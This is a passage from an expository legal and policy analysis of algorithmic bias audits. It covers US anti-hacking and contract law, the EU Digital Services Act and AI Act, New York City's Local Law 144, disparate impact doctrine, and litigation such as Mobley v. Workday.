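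In March 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr*, holding that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The judge compared the crime to trespass and reasoned that a user can break in only by getting past a real barrier, such as a password. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they don't give people fair warning that they are committing a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also let every website owner decide what counts as a crime.

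The judge didn't decide whether the US Constitution protects this kind of research, and noted that breaking the terms may still have civil consequences. The judge also left open whether a company can make further visits a crime by sending someone a letter telling them to stop. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, which the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the researchers' own side, calls "just one judge's opinion".

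The Supreme Court considered the same law a year later. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court decided by six votes to three that he had not broken the law, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive didn't matter. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a particular part of a computer system.

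The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concludes that terms restricting why someone may use a site can no longer make that use a crime. But in a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contract terms can too. If an employer forbids staff to open the games folder on their computers but doesn't lock it, an employee who plays solitaire might, in theory, still break the law. An auditor who broke a rule against using a job site for research would then face no criminal risk, but one who broke a rule that only employers may open the candidate search page might.

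Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, read the two decisions together as supporting audits with invented profiles. In 2022, the Justice Department also told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites isn't enough on its own to justify charges. A later administration could withdraw that policy, but an auditor who uses only public pages now has little reason to fear prosecution.

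### Contracts and closed accounts

Even without a criminal prosecution, a company can stop an audit by suing for breach of contract. LinkedIn brought such a claim against hiQ Labs, a business that collected data from public profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the collection probably didn't violate the anti-hacking law, but later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A university researcher who accepts the same agreement takes a similar risk, usually with less money for lawyers.

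Companies can block auditors for less than it costs to sue them. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which is about health chatbots, lists the obstacles to testing a product through its ordinary website: limits on the number of requests, puzzles that screen out automated visitors, and software that recognizes a returning device. Companies often offer programmers a separate channel that is easier to test, but it may bypass the account history and safety filters that shape what ordinary users see. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, add that some sites require a telephone number for each account, which makes it expensive to create many fake users. They consider auditors' legal position uncertain despite rulings in their favour.

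Terms of service can also bar research on an entire subject. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), organizations have begun trying out AI in job interviews and police interviews, but the terms of some language models prevent academics from testing those uses.

The best-documented dispute involved political ads on Facebook. Researchers at New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to record the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook warned the team in summer 2020, before the launch, that the extension would break its terms. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts.

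Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. Clark wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, including data about people who hadn't installed it or agreed to take part. The researchers had also put data in a public archive. They had declined Facebook's offer of its own data on ad targeting during the 2020 election, which the company considered more complete.

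This concern is partly reasonable, because volunteers can't consent on behalf of other people. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The Markup, a news organization that publicly condemned the shutdown, reported that Facebook had closed the researchers' personal accounts and left the extension running. The closures cut the team off from Facebook's public research tools, while the data collection Facebook objected to could continue.

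Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, replied to Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped that the company wasn't using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then Facebook had acknowledged that the order didn't require it to act against the researchers.

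Such disputes can also affect people who never receive a warning letter. Rebekah Tromble, who directs the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics at George Washington University, thought the law should protect researchers who scrape data while respecting users' privacy. But she said in the institute's *Platforms vs. PhDs* that the institute couldn't fund scraping tools because of its obligations to the university and its own funders.

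### Proposals for a safe harbour

In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation of AI, a rule that would protect evaluators from legal action if they met certain conditions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the companies' terms still prohibited much of the research that would find them.

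Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* recommends changes to several laws, because fixing the anti-hacking law alone would leave auditors exposed to contract and copyright claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would add protection from technical retaliation, so that a company couldn't suspend the account of someone testing in good faith. Testers would have to follow published rules, and someone could judge afterwards whether they had. The proposal concerns safety tests of the most advanced AI systems, but account suspensions can also stop a discrimination audit. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* suggests a more modest step, a standard "Research Use" clause that companies would add to their terms, with ethical oversight of the research.

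The privacy objection is strongest when an auditor collects data about real people, as Ad Observer did, and much weaker when an auditor submits invented CVs and records the scores. A safe harbour could therefore set strict rules for storing and publishing personal data without restricting tests that involve almost none.

Security is harder to reconcile with auditing because a platform can't easily distinguish an auditor's fake accounts from a fraudster's. Auditors could register in advance, but the company would know which accounts to treat well. Judging the auditor's conduct afterwards avoids that problem, but the platform's automatic defences may already have closed the accounts.

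Even without legislation, companies could promise in their terms not to sue researchers who follow set rules or suspend their accounts, as many already do for people who report security flaws. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing result.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

A safe harbour lets auditors keep asking questions, but it doesn't give them access to information that the company keeps private. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to some of that information for the largest online platforms and search engines, which are services that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. These include Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, and in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine, along with Reddit and Roblox (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

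The article creates two routes:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | What anyone can see on the service, such as posts | Internal records, such as who saw which content or how the company's own experiments turned out |
| Who can ask | Researchers, including those at non-profit organizations | "Vetted" researchers at universities and other research organizations |
| Who decides | The platform | The national regulator where the platform has its EU base |

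Both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, though vetted researchers may instead study what the platform is doing to address one. The Act's list of such risks includes harm to the right to non-discrimination, so an audit of who sees job advertisements could qualify. With non-public data, an auditor could count the men and women who saw each advertisement without having to buy advertisements or guess anyone's sex from their county.

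When the regulator approves a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must suggest another way to meet the request. A newspaper wouldn't normally count as a research organization, so the journalists who investigated COMPAS would have needed a university partner. The Act also doesn't cover risk scores, insurers' pricing or screening software that employers buy.

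Researchers could not use the route to non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Enforcement has focused on public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this data too difficult to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of the three grounds was that X obstructed researchers' access, partly through terms that forbade them to scrape public pages, a kind of rule that American auditors still have to obey.

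In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for ending the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). But Elon Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Audits that platforms pay for

The same Act requires these large platforms to assess their own systemic risks and commission an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result. The reports are public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir built a searchable library that an AI assistant can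 query. The auditors check whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, a much broader question than whether one algorithm treats two groups differently.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an audit without a clear standard may give false assurance. It cites the privacy assessments that US regulators require from companies after a settlement. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against the company on privacy several times. Even a tough audit may change little. In 2020 Facebook published a critical 89-page civil rights audit that it had commissioned, but said it wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted, and nobody could compel it to.

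### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law is more specific about what an audit must measure. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year.

An employer first decides for itself whether New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool, and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone. The law applies to software based on machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this definition under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion,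 or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law doesn't apply if an employer gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

Next, the employer or the vendor hires an auditor. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, so the company that a bad result would hurt most can choose and pay the auditor.

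The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that says yes or no, this is the usual comparison of selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

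Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 330 men and 170 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 55 percent for men and 42.5 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.77.

The median may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 66, it interviews 5.5 percent of the men and 2.3 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.42.

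Pooling can also hide gaps, as it did at pymetrics. The auditor calculates one set of ratios for the tool, often using data from several jobs or employers, so an applicant who reads the published summary can't tell how the tool treated people who applied for the same job.

Finally, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and how to ask for a different selection process. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless someone challenges it under discrimination law.

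### How few audits appeared

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents soon after enforcement began, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit may have no covered tool or may have decided its tool falls outside the definition.

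Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies used some kind of hiring software. Much of that software may only store and sort applications, so the difference doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. Still, it would be surprising if so few large employers used a covered tool in New York.

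An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because publishing may attract a lawsuit and the risk of a fine for not publishing has been small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. DLA Piper adds that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

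Better call handling will help only if applicants call. Kim and Eisler point out that many people don't know an algorithm assessed them, and that even those who do can see only their own result. An applicant whose employer has posted no notice has little basis for a complaint, because the notice would have revealed the tool. To find such employers, a regulator has to ask employers what software they use.

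Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. In 2026 the city also passed the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither step changes who decides whether a tool is covered or which ratios the auditor must calculate.

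### The EU AI Act, Colorado and Illinois

The EU's AI Act covers far more systems than New York's law but relies less on outsiders. Software is high-risk under the Act if it screens job applicants, targets job advertisements, scores people for credit or prices life or health insurance. Car insurance isn't on the list, so the Act's high-risk duties wouldn't apply to the Italian insurers that charged foreign-born drivers more.

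Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Developers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance and don't need an outside auditor. They don't have to publish impact ratios. Regulators can demand their documents and data, and in some cases their source code, but journalists and university researchers have no such right.

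These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions reached a political agreement in May to delay them (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). They now begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Colorado retreated further in May 2026, when it dropped a requirement that companies assess the impact of high-risk systems. The requirement came from a 2024 law, which supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, and had not yet taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the replacement law, whose duties start on 1 January 2027. A developer must tell the companies that use its system about its purpose, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train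 it. Someone rejected for a job, loan or home partly because of the system's output must receive a plain explanation within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision.

These rights help one person at a time. A rejected applicant may discover that the system had the wrong employment history, but not that it rejects women more often than men. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

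Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to notify people when they use it. The state doesn't require an audit either.

| Law | Who must check for bias | What the public can see | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor whom the employer or vendor chooses | Impact ratios for each tool | July 2023 |
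| EU AI Act, hiring software | The developer | No impact ratios | December 2027 |
| Colorado | Nobody | No group results | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Nobody, though discriminatory use is illegal | No group results | January 2026 |

Kim and Eisler propose requiring employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their decisions by protected group, much as many US employers already report the race and sex of their staff. Regulators could also demand a system's overall results without seeing its code. Reporting each job separately would avoid the pooling problem in New York, and the reports wouldn't depend on the employer's choice of auditor. Like other records of real decisions, they couldn't show whether the algorithm caused a gap. To find out, an investigator would still need either data on the applicants' qualifications or permission to test the system with invented applicants.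 Kim and Eisler want the courts to let such testers sue.

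## What an audit's result is worth in a discrimination claim

An audit can show that an algorithm disadvantages a group, but a court needs more evidence to hold anyone responsible. Most American lawsuits over algorithms rely on disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. An outside audit can supply much of the evidence that the effects are unequal, but little evidence that they are unjustified.

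### The steps of a disparate impact claim

The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black people at a far higher rate than white people, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

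A claim can have three stages, according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. First, the claimant must identify a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proposing an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet its needs without that effect.

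Identifying a practice is hard when people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged that the company had paid and promoted them less than men. The Supreme Court would not let them sue as one class, because thousands of managers had used their own discretion. A single algorithm that scores every applicant is much easier to identify. But pymetrics trained a separate model for each job, so a claimant might have to choose between challenging the vendor's general method and challenging one model. The choice affects the statistics because pooling the jobs hid the gaps at individual positions.

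Audits help most in proving that a disparity exists, through records of real decisions, and what caused it, through paired tests. Either kind of evidence is much stronger if it comes from the product the employer used, at about the time the claimant applied.

Outsiders largely cannot test a claim of business necessity. Employers usually defend a selection test with a validation study, which compares people's scores with their later job performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no performance data, so they could not have challenged such a study. But an auditor can sometimes show that a model predicts the wrong thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the hospital score. For example, a hiring model trained to predict whom managers promote may reflect the managers' preferences rather than what makes a good employee.

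For the last stage of the claim, an auditor can look for a fairer model or rival product that works equally well. Sending the result to the employer before suing could help, because an employer can't refuse an alternative it doesn't know about.

### How large the gap has to be

Courts don't have to follow the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies use it to decide when to look more closely at an employer, and in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) four Supreme Court justices described it as only a rule of thumb. Judges more often ask whether chance could explain the gap, and commonly look for a difference of about two standard deviations, close to the 1.96 used in the *z*-test.

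The impact ratio and the significance test can give opposite results. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine, and over eight years about 1.3 percent of Black officers and 0.3 percent of white officers tested positive. The pass rates were therefore 98.7 and 99.7 percent, an impact ratio of 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the difference was enough to establish a disparity, because with thousands of tests it was very unlikely to be chance. By contrast, an employer that hires two of ten Black applicants and four of ten white applicants has an impact ratio of 0.5, but a *z* of only about 1, so the difference could easily be chance.

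Large audits are therefore more useful in court than they may seem from their impact ratios. The pooled pymetrics gap is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule, but it comes from more than 150,000 applications by Black people, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdraws the guidelines that contain the rule, claimants can still use significance tests.

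### Why intent is harder to prove

A claim of disparate treatment requires proof that the company meant to treat people differently, not just that it knew about a disparity. A vendor that keeps selling the same product after receiving a damning audit has not, for that reason alone, intentionally discriminated.

Discrimination is easier to prove when someone has written the protected characteristic into the rules. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, for programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant in effect ran a paired test when she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. Kim and Eisler record that the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

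When a model has learned from data, a paired test may show that changing a name changes the decision, even though nobody at the company chose that effect or knew about it. Courts have not settled whether that counts as intentional discrimination, so a claimant with this evidence would be wise to claim disparate impact as well.

### A warning label for COMPAS

The need to prove intent also explains why ProPublica's error rates didn't give Black defendants a discrimination claim. Title VII doesn't apply to criminal courts because it governs employment. The US Constitution does apply to them, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), an equal protection claim has required proof of a discriminatory purpose.

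Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who challenged COMPAS, brought a due process claim rather than an equal protection claim. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge, who had seen his high COMPAS scores, sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the scores denied him due process because he couldn't check the secret formula, the scores described groups instead of him, and the formula took account of his sex.

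In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its investigation. The justices noted that Loomis could check the answers recorded about him and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. They allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

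The audit did affect the ruling. The court cited ProPublica's finding on false positives and required reports that contain COMPAS scores to include a written warning that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had questioned whether it overrates minority defendants' risk. But judges don't learn from the warning how large the error is or how to correct for it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

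### Can a tester sue?

An auditor who submits an application may be the first person to discover discrimination, but only someone who has suffered an injury can sue in federal court. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a landlord's staff told a Black tester that no apartments were available and told a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she had never wanted an apartment, because the lie injured her by violating her right under the Fair Housing Act to truthful information about available homes.

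*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to sue over a violation of the law without showing concrete harm. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because no business had seen the mistake.

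Kim and Eisler think courts could extend tester standing to algorithms without changing discrimination law, although they list *TransUnion* among the obstacles. They are probably too optimistic about invented applicants, because it is hard to say who suffers a concrete harm when software rejects a CV that belongs to nobody. A real tester who applies under her own name is closer to the one in *Havens*, but Title VII has no equivalent right to truthful information about jobs. In 2000, a federal appeals court allowed employment testers to sue, but courts outside its circuit don't have to follow it.

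Organizations that run tests also face limits on when they can sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a group can't establish the injury it needs to sue simply by spending money to investigate something it opposes. It is safer for auditors to give their evidence to a real applicant to use in their own claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him file another.

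In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims against Workday to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Title VII defines an employer to include its agents. Lin reasoned that a vendor becomes an agent when employers hand over a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses software or people to do it. A company that sells spreadsheets isn't an agent, even if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers.

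Nobody had audited Workday's tools for the case. For the disparity, Lin relied on the number of rejections across many employers and on allegations about biased training data and personality tests. For causation, Lin also cited the timing of the rejections and research on algorithmic bias, including the example of Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which had disadvantaged women. Audits of other products can thus help a claim survive its first test, when the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true.

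That test is lenient. If an applicant had a 2 percent chance of getting each job and the decisions were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be 13 percent. One person's record also can't show how younger or white applicants fared. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted the result.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim of age discrimination on behalf of people aged 40 or over whom Workday's AI did not recommend. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler take this as a sign that an algorithm is the kind of practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart*. But Lin decided only that Mobley had "substantially alleged"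 such a policy. The immediate effect was to let the claimants notify others who might join, and Workday can still present evidence that its system is not a unified policy.

Workday argued that employers can switch its AI features on or off and that any effect would vary by employer. Lin replied that claimants can use statistics to prove a policy's overall effect even if some employers show no gap. Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin didn't accept the group's size as a reason to keep its members uninformed. By April 2026 the case had thousands of plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

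In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken Workday's view. Even if Lin is right, age claims are harder to win than race claims. An employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if the claimant proposes a less discriminatory alternative.

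### The evidence Workday kept

The claimants in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) have struggled to obtain the data an audit would need. In 2025 they asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's bias evaluation. Workday said no such data existed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this. Workday could still have estimated membership from names or other details, but the order doesn't explain how the company measured bias.

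A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday didn't waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, therefore advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing.

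Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the customers own that data under the contract. The claimants had demanded records from some customers, who told them to ask Workday. Beeler ordered Workday to produce documents about the make-up of its own workforce, because the company uses its own tools. These documents might show what Workday knew about disparities, but they can't replace records of who applied to Workday's customers and what scores they received.

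The rulings make outside audits more valuable, since a vendor's lawyers can't claim privilege over a test they had no part in. For the study of four million applications, researchers had the kind of records that Mobley's lawyers lack. The study may be relevant to the case, because the complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics. But its published results concern race and sex, not age, which is the basis of the nationwide group claim.

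Lin let further claims proceed in June 2026. According to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026), Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for screening it carried out from its California headquarters, even if the applicant lived elsewhere. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for disability. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that they consider only qualifications (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

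Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Lin refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. Both sides were still gathering evidence, so these rulings establish who can sue and on what theory but don't decide whether the software discriminates.

### A settlement over tenant scores

A lawsuit over rental applications went further towards a remedy. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who used a government voucher to help pay rent, failed to get an apartment after a company called SafeRent gave her a low score. She and others sued in 2022. They argued that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and ignored that a voucher guarantees much of the payment.

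The claimants had not audited the score. They relied on general evidence that Black and Hispanic people have worse credit histories on average and are more likely to use vouchers. In July 2023 a federal judge allowed their claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed, although landlords, not SafeRent, made the final decisions.

SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting liability. It agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers unless an independent organization acceptable to the claimants had validated the score. The settlement therefore made an outside audit a condition of selling landlords scores for those applicants, although no such audit had played a direct part in the case. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the old score was discriminatory.

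### Does the doctrine fit algorithms?

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers for whom judges devised it. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an investigator can run it again with different inputs. It is also a single process, whereas a manager's decision may reflect stated rules, unconscious bias and office culture. The secrecy of a model's reasoning doesn't trouble them, because nobody could observe a manager's reasoning either. They say claimants' main problem is a lack of information, which new discrimination law would not solve.

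*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, is much less hopeful. Machine learning looks for patterns that predict an outcome. If that outcome matters to the job, an employer can defend the model by showing that it predicts well, so the law may accept it even when the patterns reflect past prejudice. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim (not the Kim of Kim and Eisler) likewise calls the doctrine "a poor fit". If a correlation is enough to justify a practice, the defence is nearly automatic, because the model was built to find correlations. She would require employers to show that a model is statistically sound and that its predictions are meaningful for the work.

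Suppose a hiring model favours people who live near the workplace because they stay in the job longer, and the nearby neighbourhoods are mostly white. An audit could establish the racial gap in its recommendations and trace it to distance. The employer could answer with accurate figures showing that nearby staff do stay longer. The claimant would then have to find another way to predict who will stay, or persuade the court that the benefit is too small to count as a necessity.

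Kim and Eisler reply that a company will struggle to justify a model it can't explain. But a company can compare a model's scores with later job performance without knowing how the model works. Barocas and Selbst therefore have the stronger argument about business necessity, unless courts demand an explanation as well as a correlation. Kim and Eisler are more persuasive about the earlier stages, and the rulings on Workday's data support their view that claimants lack information. They overstate how stable algorithms are, since a vendor can replace a model before anyone tests it again.

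Correcting a disparity carries a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using them would make it liable. The court also said that employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. An employer is therefore safer auditing a model before anyone applies than changing the results afterwards.

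### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact theory in civil rights cases. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley's case against Workday.

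The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines allow liability for effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

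*Ricci* shows that the worry about race-based decisions has some basis. But the existing doctrine doesn't require equal results, since an employer can keep a test it has shown to be job-related. Under the Justice Department's reading, a gap in selection rates would count only as a possible sign of intent. A paired test might still be powerful evidence, because it rules out innocent explanations. An audit like the one of pymetrics, which found gaps but no motive, would be much weaker evidence.

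The opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and a later administration could withdraw it. But Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court, where a judge could adopt them.

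Federal agencies have also moved against the doctrine outside employment.

| Area | Federal action | Can private claimants still sue over effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | The housing department proposed deleting its disparate impact rule in January 2026 | Yes. The Supreme Court recognized these claims in 2015 |
| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its lending rules | Uncertain. The Supreme Court has never decided |
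| Programmes with federal funding | The Justice Department deleted its disparate impact rules in December 2025 | No. The Supreme Court ruled this out for race in 2001 |

Agencies can do things that private claimants can't easily do, such as demand records from a company before anyone sues. If agencies stop looking for discrimination, more of that work falls to journalists, researchers and rejected applicants.

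### What the states can still do

State officials can act under their own laws, and they can count a company's failure to audit its models against it. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its lending practices. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

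The Illinois law on AI in employment covers discriminatory effects, so a claimant there doesn't need to prove intent. Under California's employment regulations, which have addressed automated decisions since October 2025, a company's bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant to a claim, as are the quality of the tests and the company's response to the results.

This gives Californian employers a reason to commission good audits, but it is in tension with the ruling on Workday's privilege. An employer that cites favourable results in its defence will probably have to show the other side the data behind them, so it can't easily rely on the tests and also keep them secret.

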